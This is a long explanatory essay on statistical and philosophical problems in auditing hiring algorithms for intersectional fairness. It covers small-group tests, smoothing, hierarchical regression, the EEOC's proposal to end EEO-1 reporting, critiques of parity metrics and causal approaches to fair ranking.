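With 1,024 groups, there are 523,776 pairs to compare. Correcting for that many comparisons raises the sample needed to detect a gap of this size fairly modestly, from 133 people per group to about 540. Across all the groups, however, that is more than half a million applicants.

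An auditor can also compare each group with everyone else, which takes four tests instead of six. Black women's rate is 34%, against 48.7% for the other 300 applicants, which gives a z of 2.55, just above the corrected threshold of 2.50. The same figures can therefore be statistically significant or not, depending on which comparisons the auditor planned. A plaintiff who names one group and one comparison in advance needs no correction, but choosing the comparison after seeing the figures brings back the multiple-comparisons problem.

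### Why the lowest ratio exaggerates the gap

Suppose an employer gives every applicant the same 50% chance of being selected, and an auditor divides the applicants into eight groups of 20. The true ratio of selection rates between any two groups is 1. But the observed rates will vary by chance, and the auditor compares the lowest with the highest. On average the lowest rate will be 34% and the highest 66%, for a ratio of about 0.52.

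| People in each of eight groups | Average lowest rate | Average highest rate | Average lowest ratio | How often the ratio is below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 66% | 0.52 | 99% of the time |
| 100 | 43% | 57% | 0.75 | About 75% of the time |
| 1,000 | 48% | 52% | 0.91 | Almost never |

With two groups of 20 instead of eight groups of 20, the average ratio would be just under 0.8. An employer can therefore look worse simply because an auditor adds attributes.

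The same thing happens with the running example's four groups of 100. If every applicant had a 45% chance of being selected, the lowest ratio would fall below 0.8 nearly half the time, and to 0.68 or lower about 7% of the time. Applying the four-fifths rule to all the combinations without a significance test would therefore flag nearly half of such employers, even though they treat the four groups identically.

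Differential fairness has the same bias, because ε also depends on the two most extreme groups. Kristian Lum, who co-wrote the Himmelreich paper, had earlier found with other colleagues that many fairness metrics ignore statistical uncertainty, "exaggerating the extent of performance disparities" (quoted in Himmelreich et al.).

### Smoothing the counts

In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, the employer selected none of the 20 Black women and 80 of the 180 white women. The lowest ratio is 0 and ε is infinite, which would be equally true if only one Black woman had applied and been unlucky. Smoothing avoids this by adding a few imaginary people to each group before calculating the rates:

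smoothed rate = (number selected + α) / (number in group + 2α)

Additive smoothing adds α imaginary selections and α imaginary rejections to each group. With α = 1, the rate for Black women is (0 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 4.5%. For white women it is (80 + 1) / (180 + 2), or 44.5%. The ratio is 0.10, and ε is ln(44.5/4.5), or about 2.28.

The answer depends heavily on α.

| α | Smoothed rate for Black women | Smoothed rate for white women | Ratio | ε |
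|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 44.5% | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 44.5% | 0.10 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 44.7% | 0.37 | 0.99 |

Smoothing also pulls every group's selection rate towards 50%, which can badly distort the rates for a job that few applicants get. Suppose an employer selects 20 of 1,000 white men and none of 20 Black women. With α at 1, the smoothed rates are 2.1% and 4.5%, so Black women appear about twice as likely to be selected as white men, even though none were selected. Adding imaginary people who are selected at the overall rate would avoid this.

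### Estimating small groups from larger ones

A regression can estimate a small group's rate from the larger groups it belongs to. Logistic regression, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, works with log-odds, the logarithm of selections divided by rejections. In its simplest form,

log-odds = starting value + effect of being a woman + effect of being Black

Fitted to the running example, the regression gives selection rates of 53.1% for white men, 44.9% for white women and for Black men, and 37.1% for Black women. The lowest ratio is 0.70, close to the observed 0.68. But the regression has no term specific to Black women. In the earlier example, where the employer selects 20% of white men and Black women and 60% of the other two groups, it gives 40% for all four, so the disparity doesn't appear in its estimates.

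Foulds and colleagues proposed a compromise, hierarchical logistic regression:

1. A regression like the one above predicts the log-odds for each combined group.
2. Each group's true log-odds may differ from its prediction. The model learns from all the groups how large these differences typically are, a quantity written σ.
3. The final estimate lies between the prediction and the group's own rate, and moves towards the group's own rate as the group gets larger.

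The share of the weight that goes to the group's own log-odds is roughly

σ² / (σ² + 1/(n × p × (1 − p)))

where n is the group's size and p its observed rate. Take σ as 0.2 and hold the prediction for Black women at 37.1%. If the observed rate is 34%, the estimate is 36.1% with 50 Black women, 35.6% with 100 and 34.3% with 1,000.

This starts from the assumption that the disadvantages of sex and race simply add up (in log-odds), which Crenshaw's argument gives reason to doubt. Enough data can outweigh the assumption, but the smallest groups have the least data. Even the running example has too little. Its interaction is −12 percentage points, but with 100 people per group z is only about −1.2, so an auditor could not rule out that the two penalties simply add up. Ruling that out would take about 260 people in each group.

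Christine Herlihy and colleagues developed a related method in *A Structured Regression Approach for Evaluating Model Performance Across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024). They report accurate estimates even for very small groups. They also use goodness-of-fit tests to check whether a simple set of effects can explain the differences between groups or particular combinations need their own terms.

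To test the methods on scarce data, Foulds and colleagues estimated ε from 1% of each of two datasets and compared the results with estimates from the full data. The table gives the average error. The smoothing in the second row and the last four methods are Bayesian, meaning that they average over all the plausible values of a model's settings instead of picking the single best ones.

| Method | Error in ε, Adult | Error in ε, COMPAS |
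|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.614 | 2.083 |
| Neural network | 2.210 | 0.884 |

The two regressions did best. Naive Bayes, which assumes that sex and race are unrelated among people with the same outcome, did far worse than raw counts on COMPAS. The neural network did worse than raw counts on both datasets, probably because it had too many parameters for so little data.

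The improvements are large, but so are the remaining errors. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of 0.223, so an error of 0.341 is larger than the entire permitted gap. The comparison also lacks an independent correct value, since the "full data" figure is the median of all the models' results.

In a second test, Foulds and colleagues kept the real group sizes but generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew the true ε. Hierarchical regression and an average of all the models came closest to it overall. For the data based on Adult, the range of plausible values from the smoothed counts did not include the true ε.

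Reporting a range can still support a firm conclusion. On COMPAS, Foulds and colleagues estimated how much larger ε was for the program's risk ratings than for actual rearrests. The hierarchical model put the increase at about 0.5, with half of its estimates between 0.35 and 0.65. Although the exact size of the increase is uncertain, it is clear that ε was larger for the risk ratings.

### Tests that adapt to group size

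Instead of improving the estimate, an auditor can ask whether the data are good enough to support any conclusion about a group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* sets out a procedure for comparing a group's selection rate with everyone else's:

1. Count the selections and rejections inside the group and outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error much as the z-test above does.
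3. If any count is smaller, start by treating all rates as equally plausible, update them with the counts, and have a computer draw thousands of plausible gaps. The middle 95% of these form the range.
4. Report a disparity if the 95% range does not include zero.

In the running example, the four counts are 34, 66, 146 and 154, so the Wald test applies. Black women's selection rate is 14.7 points below everyone else's, with a range of 3.8 to 25.5 points, which counts as a disparity. In the pool of 1,000, the employer selected none of the 20 Black women, so the small-group version applies. It gives a range of roughly 24 to 42 points, which is enough to establish a disparity even in a group this small.

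The procedure also gives the smallest group in which any disparity could be significant. If the employer rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections for a significant result. If it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. By the same reasoning, an employer that hires 2% of applicants could reject every member of a group of about 180 without the disparity being significant. Small groups are therefore hardest to audit when jobs are competitive. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, calls the range below the minimum size a "no-power zone".

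The researchers tried the procedure on programs trained on COMPAS and Adult, randomly splitting each dataset into training and test data 20 times. They compared it with a fixed rule that reports any gap above ten percentage points. For one small group in COMPAS, the fixed rule reported a disparity in about half of the splits, while the procedure never did. For one large group in Adult, the procedure found a significant gap that the fixed rule did not report.

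A test can be consistent without being accurate, as when it always returns "not enough evidence" for a small group. Accuracy can't be checked in these data because nobody knows the true gap. The procedure also applies the same 5% significance level to every group, regardless of the number of groups. With 1,024 groups and no real disparities, it would report about 51 disparities by chance.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* misdescribes the four-fifths rule, which limits the ratio of two selection rates, as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between them.

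### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

If the data on a group are too thin, somebody has to decide whether to presume that a program is fair. Himmelreich and colleagues built two measures on opposite answers, along with three requirements that they think any measure for combined groups should meet:

- **Minimal justice.** The standard should be no lower for disadvantaged groups. Weighting gaps by group size fails this if those groups are small.
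- **Consistent conceptualization.** A measure should apply its idea of fairness to everyone. Molina and Loiseau's probabilistic version falls short because it tolerates severe discrimination as long as it affects few enough people.
- **Incentive compatibility.** A developer should not be able to get a better score by collecting less data or by making predictions it knows to be wrong.

The paper's example for the third requirement is a program that is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The size-weighted score multiplies the group's share of the data by the accuracy gap, giving 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, and accuracy stays the same, the score rises to 0.14 (the paper mistakenly gives 0.014). The program then looks less fair than if the developer had left the group out.

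Their own measures ask whether a program works well enough for every group, not whether it works equally well. For each group they calculate

performance ± 1.64 × √(performance × (1 − performance) / group size)

The "optimist" assumes that the program is fair and uses the lowest upper limit of any group, while the "pessimist" assumes that it is unfair and uses the lowest lower limit. For selection rates in the running example, Black women have both the lowest lower limit (26.2%) and the lowest upper limit (41.8%) of the four groups. The optimist would accept a claim that the employer selects at least 41.8% of every group, since it is consistent with the data, but the pessimist would accept only 26.2%. With 1,000 people in each group, the optimist's figure would be 36.5% and the pessimist's would be 31.5%.

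Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's measure could discourage developers from collecting data, because less data means a higher upper limit. To test whether less data raises the score in practice, they trained programs on 18 benchmark datasets, using between 10% and 100% of the members of the worst-scoring group. The optimist's score generally rose as the data grew, apparently because the programs became more accurate. But they measured accuracy partly on the same people they had used for training, which tends to overstate it, so the results are only modestly reassuring.

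The formula also fails for the very smallest groups. If an employer selects none of a group's members, the selection rate and the margin of error (the part after the ± sign) are both 0. The formula therefore gives a rate of zero with no uncertainty, even if the group had only one applicant. Smoothing the rate first, or using the small-group test above, would fix this.

A disparate-impact case resembles the optimist's approach, because the plaintiff has to prove the disparity. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the small number of Black women counted against Moore. The pessimist's approach would pressure the employer to collect more data, but an employer with few Black applicants might never pass, however fairly it treated them.

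### When nobody records race or sex

None of these methods can correct figures that leave people out in a biased way. Suppose that, in the running example, 20 of the 66 Black women the employer rejected had left the race question blank. The records would then show 34 selections out of 80, or 42.5%, and the ratio to white men would be 0.85 instead of 0.68. A larger sample with the same pattern of blanks would still give the wrong ratio, but the result would look more certain.

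On 21 July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1, the largest regular source of figures on race and sex at work in the United States. Since 1966, employers with at least 100 workers, and some smaller federal contractors, have had to file this form every year. It counts workers in each job category by race and sex together, so it has a separate figure for Black women. The proposal would also end similar reports from unions, schools and state and local governments.

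The form counts employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it, but it does show which groups reach which jobs. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that women held 34.5% of executive and senior manager posts in 2023, up from 29.2% a decade earlier. White and Asian women had reached a share of these posts in line with their share of the workforce, but Black and Hispanic women were still far behind, a difference that the figure for all women does not show.

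The proposal changes selection records less. Private employers would still have to keep application forms and other hiring records for a year. But apprenticeship programmes would no longer have to record applicants' race and sex, and unions would stop reporting on their applicants and the people they refer for jobs. The wider duty to keep selection figures by race and sex comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which the commission is withdrawing separately.

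The EEOC gives four main reasons:

- Employers may see an imbalance in their figures, fear an investigation and discriminate to correct it. Others may see balanced figures and wrongly conclude that they have nothing to fix.
- The racial categories are arbitrary and have changed repeatedly. Some forms in the 1970s counted people from the Indian subcontinent as white. Broad categories also hide differences within them, such as between Korean and Indian workers.
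- The government may be violating the Constitution by making every large employer classify workers by race when nobody has accused it of anything. The commission can instead request records when it investigates a complaint.
- Ending the form would save private employers about $273 million a year and the commission nearly $4 million.

The cost estimate doesn't add up. The proposal gives 5.24 million hours of work at $34.87 an hour, which comes to about $183 million.

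Olson and Savage report that former Democratic commissioners and legal counsel rejected the first reason as "simply inaccurate and unsupported speculation". They said there was little evidence that companies routinely use the figures to set quotas, and that tracking them prompts employers to look for unnecessary barriers. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, who cast the only vote against the proposal, said that staff use the form to judge whether a complaint is part of a wider pattern. She cited a current investigation of a California supermarket chain that allegedly refused to hire non-Hispanic people. The form showed that nearly all the chain's employees were Hispanic.

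Civil rights groups object to losing the information. Deborah Vagins of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said, "If you cannot measure problems, you cannot address them" (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The National Women's Law Center argued that without the figures, the commission could more easily justify priorities based on politics.

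The agency is right that an imbalance does not prove discrimination. Its complaint about broad categories is also fair, but it is a reason to collect more detailed figures rather than none. Relying on investigations makes the small-group problem worse, because a single employer may have too few Black women in senior posts for any of the tests above, while the EEO-1 covers more than 50 million workers and allows comparisons across whole industries. Investigations also usually depend on complaints, which worked poorly in New York's enforcement of Local Law 144.

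The constitutional argument depends on whether collecting racial data is itself a racial classification that needs special justification. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court in Texas rejected a similar challenge to the census, distinguishing between gathering information and using it to treat people differently. The EEOC replies that its own categories go beyond collection because they help pick "winners and losers".

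Public comments on the proposal closed on 24 August 2026. Greene reports that the commission had not announced this year's collection by the end of May. As of July, it had not published the figures it collected for 2024, so the 2023 figures were the latest available to the public.

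## Which groups should count, and what parity metrics leave out

Even an employer with complete records has to decide which attributes to record and how finely to divide them. Auditors combine race and sex because overall figures for women or for Black applicants can mask a disparity within either group. Figures for Black women can also mask a disparity affecting, for instance, those who are older, disabled or born abroad. The same reasoning then seems to call for adding more attributes, and then still more.

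### The regress of groups

Research on pay shows how the list of groups to count grows. In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, Gasdaglis and Madva cite 2013 US figures showing that Black men earned 75% as much as white men, white women 78% and Black women 64%. If the race and gender penalties added up, Black women would have earned 53%. The gap between men and women was 22 points among white workers but only 11 among Black workers, so neither race nor gender has a fixed effect on pay.

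A 2014 experiment by Pedulla gives a reason to add sexual orientation. Participants suggested a starting salary for a fictional applicant for a job as a shop manager. They suggested less for a straight Black man or a gay white man than for a straight white man, but no less for a gay Black man.

Set out in steps, the argument for adding attributes is:

1. A process can treat every group on a list equally and still treat a smaller group within one of them badly.
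2. This remains possible however many attributes the list includes, until each group contains one person.
3. An auditor should check every group that a process could be treating badly.
4. The auditor should therefore keep adding attributes until each group contains one person.

If groups are divided until each contains one applicant, every group's selection rate is either 0% or 100%, so the rates are equal only if the employer selects everyone or nobody. A lottery would give every individual the same chance, but the philosopher Youjin Kong doubts that a measure blind to race and gender could address bias against women of colour. Kong's paper *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022) discusses the regress into ever smaller groups at length.

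The judge in *DeGraffenreid* feared an endless supply of new protected classes. Gasdaglis and Madva describe a worse danger, that no protected class would remain. Suppose twelve Asian American women sue over racial and sexual harassment. If every attribute changes the nature of discrimination, the employer can reply that the twelve cannot sue as a group, because a middle-class woman of Vietnamese descent and a working-class woman of Chinese descent did not suffer the same wrong.

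The third step is the weak one. The fact that a process could harm some group is not evidence that it does, and an auditor who tests thousands of groups will find many disparities that are due to chance. Gasdaglis and Madva avoid the regress by treating intersectionality as a guide to research instead of a theory that every category depends on every other. They borrow Kant's idea of a regulative ideal, an aim that directs inquiry without guaranteeing that the world will fit it. Researchers keep looking for differences within groups and similarities between them, and use the evidence to decide which categories are useful. This removes the logical problem, but regulators writing next year's audit rules still need a list of groups to test.

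### Where to stop

An audit could use the attributes that the law protects. The EEOC's list, as Gasdaglis and Madva give it, has eight: age, disability, genetic information, national origin, pregnancy, race or colour, religion, and sex. Even with two values each, these make 256 full combinations, and religion and national origin have far more than two. Kong objects that the law changes slowly. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is recent, and an audit that followed the law would have ignored both before that protection existed. A legal list suits an employer that wants to know whether it might lose a lawsuit, but it can't show whether the law protects the right people.

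Evidence of past disadvantage could fill some of the gaps. Kong imagines a company that trains a hiring program on 25 years of job applications to predict which applicants are likely to stay and be promoted. The program gives lower ratings to Asian women, whom the company rarely promoted. It also rates Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees above Asian American men with West Coast degrees. A history of discrimination explains the first pattern, but the second may be a coincidence.

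But the history of each attribute does not reliably predict how people with a combination of attributes will fare, as Pedulla's results for gay Black applicants show. In some of the résumé experiments, Black men did worst, not Black women. Software can also create a disadvantage that a group never had before.

A third option is to count groups that are socially salient, meaning that people notice who belongs to them and treat their members differently in many areas of life. Black women meet this test and graduates of West Coast universities probably don't. But people may overlook a group because their systems have no place for it. Kong gives the example of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans feminine person, at airport security. The body scanner's operator has to choose "male" or "female", and either choice leads to an alarm. An auditor could not compare false alarms for nonbinary passengers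 with those for other passengers, because the scanner has no nonbinary category.

The auditor could also stop subdividing groups once they become too small to test reliably. Ferrara explains that the smallest disparity a test can detect depends on the size of the group. If the overall selection rate is 45%, the rate for a group of 400 has to differ from it by about five percentage points to be statistically significant. For a group of 100 the difference has to be about ten points, and for a group of 25 about 20. Each time an attribute splits a group in half, the smallest detectable disparity grows by about 41%.

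Kong replies that a group may be small because of discrimination, so this rule would excuse the most thorough exclusion. General Motors' St. Louis plant, with its one Black woman, is an example. Kong is right about which groups matter, but a rate based on three people is still unreliable. An audit can respect both points by listing small groups with their numbers and drawing no conclusions from rates based on too few people.

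### Merging groups to train a program, and separating them to check it

The number of groups also matters to developers, since a program may learn little from a group with few members. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tested how finely to divide people during training. Using 2018 census data from California, they compared an ordinary program with five fairness methods. They measured the largest gap between groups in the average score a program gave to people whose correct answer was "yes".

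In one experiment, Wang and colleagues labelled Asian and Pacific Islander people as a single group, as two groups, or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. Training on the finest labels often didn't work best, even though they always measured the gap between the finest groups. When the task was to predict who travelled more than 20 minutes to work, the method of Kearns and colleagues produced the smallest gap, three percentage points, using only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that programs may fit small groups too closely, or that some groups are similar enough to learn from together.

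Knowing a category's history also wasn't enough to decide how to group people. In the 2000 census, 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race also said they were Hispanic, which suggests treating "Other" as its own group. That often worked best for predicting employment, but for predicting income, two of the methods did better when each person in "Other" was given the racial label of the most similar person outside it.

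Wang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the training groups by experiment, guided by knowledge of the setting. They recommend measuring fairness on the most specific groups available, with error bars for small ones. A developer can merge Hmong and Cambodian people in training when data is scarce, then audit the two groups separately to see whether the program works poorly for either. Wang and colleagues' tasks did not include hiring decisions, so the best grouping for a hiring program could be different.

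They also tested whether a program can learn to make predictions about Black women from data on other people. They trained it on one group at a time, using the same number of examples for each, and tested it on Black women. The table shows how often it gave a randomly chosen Black woman whose correct answer was "yes" a higher score than one whose correct answer was "no". Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

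| Group used for training | Income | Public health insurance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| White women | 77% | 71% | 63% |
| Black men | 75% | 73% | 64% |
| White men | 76% | 72% | 59% |

Each figure has a margin of error of one or two points. For income, the training group made little difference. For insurance, a mixture of data on white women and Black men worked nearly as well as data on Black women. For travel time, the mixture did worse, though the results were noisy. The method in *Leveling up in Intersectional Fairness*, which generates data on Black women from data on women and on Black people, may therefore suit only some tasks.

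On the income data, the most successful method cut the largest gap among Black women, Black men, white women and white men from 13.9 points to 2.8, but the group with the most high earners still tended to rank above the group with the fewest, as it did under every method. If many employers use such programs, the same people may come out slightly behind each time. The usual metrics don't measure this pattern. Wang and colleagues point out that swapping the labels "Black women" and "white men" would not change the metrics' values.

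### Kong's objection to parity

For Kong, that indifference to who is behind is a sign that the metrics have left out the main subject of intersectionality. The argument runs as follows:

1. Computer scientists usually call a system intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as the selection rate, is about equal across combinations of protected attributes.
2. Intersectionality is mainly about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together. Black women are at a disadvantage because of these structures, not because they have two attributes.
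3. A system can produce equal statistics while it reflects those structures and helps to maintain them.
4. A system that helps to maintain them is not fair to women of colour.
5. Equal statistics therefore do not show that a system is fair to women of colour.

Kong supports the third premise with an example from philosophy, where only about 40 Black women had ever earned a US doctorate, according to a 2016 estimate. In the example, thirty white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme, which admits a third of each group. The admission rates are equal, but the new class has ten white men and one Black woman. Few Black women applied partly because they have few mentors in the field and their interests are often treated as marginal. Kong thinks it may be fairer to admit two of the Black women, or all three.

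Some harms involve no selection rate. Safiya Noble found that a Google search for "black girls" returned mostly pornographic sites, an insult that equalising a rate would not have addressed. Google later changed the result.

Kong calls removing statistical gaps "weak" fairness and using algorithms to oppose oppression "strong" fairness. For a program that predicts reoffending, strong fairness would mean asking whether its purpose is to keep people in prison or to help them stay out. *(Un)Fairness in AI* (2022), a shorter version of the argument on the Blog of the APA, adds that the communities most affected should help develop such programs.

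One reply is that a metric can detect a harm without explaining it. Kong's own leading example, *Gender Shades*, illustrates this. The face programs in that study misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Kong traces the failure to unrepresentative photographs, the people who collected them and the lack of diversity at technology companies. But those explanations became urgent because somebody had compared error rates for combined groups. Kong accepts that equalising such rates is "a step forward". Failing a parity test is still evidence of a problem, even though Kong's argument shows that an employer can't prove its fairness by passing one.

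The admissions example goes further, because the complaint is about the equal rates themselves. A selection rate counts only people who applied, which is part of the problem. Comparing applicants with everyone qualified to apply would reveal the shortage of Black women, and the Uniform Guidelines already let agencies disregard a passing ratio when an employer has discouraged applications. Kong's remedy is harder to defend legally. Admitting two-thirds of Black women and one-third of white men gives white men an impact ratio of 0.5, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Strong fairness also lacks an agreed test, so two auditors who shared its aims could disagree about whether a program had met them.

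### One gap, different remedies

Causal methods try to measure something that parity metrics leave out, which is how a gap came about. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking*, imagine a moving company that ranks applicants by an overall score, based partly on how much they can lift. Their model has two equations:

lifting = effect of gender and race + individual variation

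overall score = effect of lifting, gender and race + individual variation

In their invented data, women's lifting scores are one point lower than men's on average, and each point of lifting adds 0.8 to the overall score. The company also subtracts 0.12 from women's overall scores and 0.08 from Black people's. The average Black woman therefore scores 1 point lower than the average white man (0.8 + 0.12 + 0.08).

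To correct the ranking, they estimate what each applicant would have scored as a Black woman and rank applicants by those estimates. Each applicant's lifting score stays the same if lifting is a fair basis for hiring, and otherwise changes too. The last row of the table adds a company with the same gap but a different cause.

| Situation | Part of the gap to remove | Gap left | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
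| The job requires heavy lifting | 0.20 | 0.80 | Stop marking people down for race and sex |
| Crews use equipment, so lifting hardly matters | 1.00 | 0 | Stop that and drop the lifting test |
| Everyone lifts equally well, and the company marks Black women down by a full point | 1.00 | 0 | Stop marking people down; the lifting test can stay |

The difference in average scores is one point in all three rows. The equations can also include an extra effect for Black women, though this example has none.

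Equal averages can also hide discrimination. *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020), an extended version of the same work, added a case in which Black applicants score 0.1 points higher on lifting. This adds 0.08 to their overall score, exactly the amount the company deducts for being Black. Black and white applicants of the same sex then have equal average scores, so a parity test on race finds no disparity, even though the company marks down every Black applicant.

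These effects are harder to estimate accurately from data. In the original ranking of 2,000 simulated applicants, white men were 40% of the pool and took more than 60% of the top places. After a correction that treated lifting as fair, white men's share of the top places was just over their share of applicants, but Black men's share was 1.5 times their share of applicants. Under the model's equations, the two groups of men should have done equally well, so the correction seems to have overshot.

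The choice of what counts as fair can matter even more with real data. The same researchers ranked 4,162 defendants from COMPAS for early release or support, with the lowest predicted risk first. When they treated the number of earlier arrests as fair evidence, more Black defendants reached the top of the list than in the original ranking. When they treated arrests as a product of racial discrimination, the first 500 defendants were all Black, though the first 1,000 and 1,500 roughly matched the makeup of the whole pool. The dataset cannot show which ranking is right, because that depends on how police decided whom to arrest.

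### Whether race and sex can be causes

The method works only if the equations describe the world correctly. For example, no unrecorded factor, such as previous experience in the trade, can affect both lifting and the overall score. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich acknowledge that such assumptions generally can't be tested. They put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that the world is already reasonably just, for instance by treating arrests as a fair factor.

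A deeper problem is what it means to ask how an applicant would have scored as a Black woman. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports the objection, known by the slogan "no causation without manipulation", that race and gender cannot count as causes because nobody can change them in an experiment. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the difficulty that one must first specify what race is. The imagined change is small if race is only skin colour, but if race includes family history, the schools a person could attend and how strangers treat her, the change would alter so much of her life that it is unclear what would remain of the original applicant.

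According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that causal models of this kind reduce race to its outward signs. Other critics reject the assumption of modularity, which is that one part of a causal system can change while the rest keeps working as before. Gender may shape so much of social life that it cannot be changed separately.

Defenders point to experiments that come close. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) calls it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes, and notes that researchers can randomise the names on job applications. Those experiments do find an effect, but it is only the reader's response to the race or sex that a name suggests. In the moving company example, that response corresponds to the 0.08 and 0.12 that the company takes off directly. The experiments do not show why women lift less or why some applicants went to better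 schools. Claims about direct discrimination therefore have firmer support than claims about how race and sex shaped an applicant's qualifications.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which the causal laws stay the same and any difference is traced back to earlier circumstances. This avoids assuming modularity, but someone still has to define the groups.

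### The case against correcting by group

Kong argues that parity metrics do too little about race and sex, while other critics object that they do too much. These critics argue that official racial categories are arbitrary, that each applicant deserves treatment as an individual, and that an employer that adjusts results by group is discriminating. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact rests partly on this last point.

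The history of racial categories gives the first point some support. Wang and colleagues describe how the grouping "Asian Pacific Islander" arose in the late 1960s from a political movement that sought to unite disparate communities. A federal mandate split the category in 1997, but researchers still often combine the two groups, even though they face very different stereotypes. By 2010, "Other" was the third-largest racial category in the census.

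But people can act on a category whatever its origins. A recruiter who rejects applicants with typically Black names harms them even if race has no biological basis. Iris Marion Young, whom Gasdaglis and Madva quote, argued that treating people only as individuals obscures oppression, because nobody can describe a systematic disadvantage without referring to the groups that suffer it. For example, a rejected applicant cannot tell from her own case alone whether she was discriminated against or just unlucky.

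Because group boundaries are arbitrary, it is better to test several groupings than to abandon them all. A disparity that appears for Asian applicants as a whole and for most of the communities within that category does not depend on where officials drew the line. A disparity that appears under only one grouping is more suspect. Some researchers have proposed using software to find "race-like" categories automatically, but Wang and colleagues warn that without human oversight, software could, for example, assign a nonbinary person to the wrong gender.

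Whether a correction is itself discrimination depends on how the employer makes it. If the moving company drops a lifting test that the job doesn't require, it applies the same rule to everyone. If it keeps the test and adds 0.20 to each Black woman's score, it treats applicants differently by race and sex, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to adjust employment-test scores on those grounds. The objection is therefore strong against using the causal ranking to choose whom to hire, and against Kong's higher admission rate for Black women. It is much weaker against using the same model to find which step produces a gap and then changing that step for everyone. Timing also matters. Redesigning a test before anyone takes it deprives nobody of a result, whereas New Haven lost *Ricci* after it threw out exam results that firefighters had already earned.
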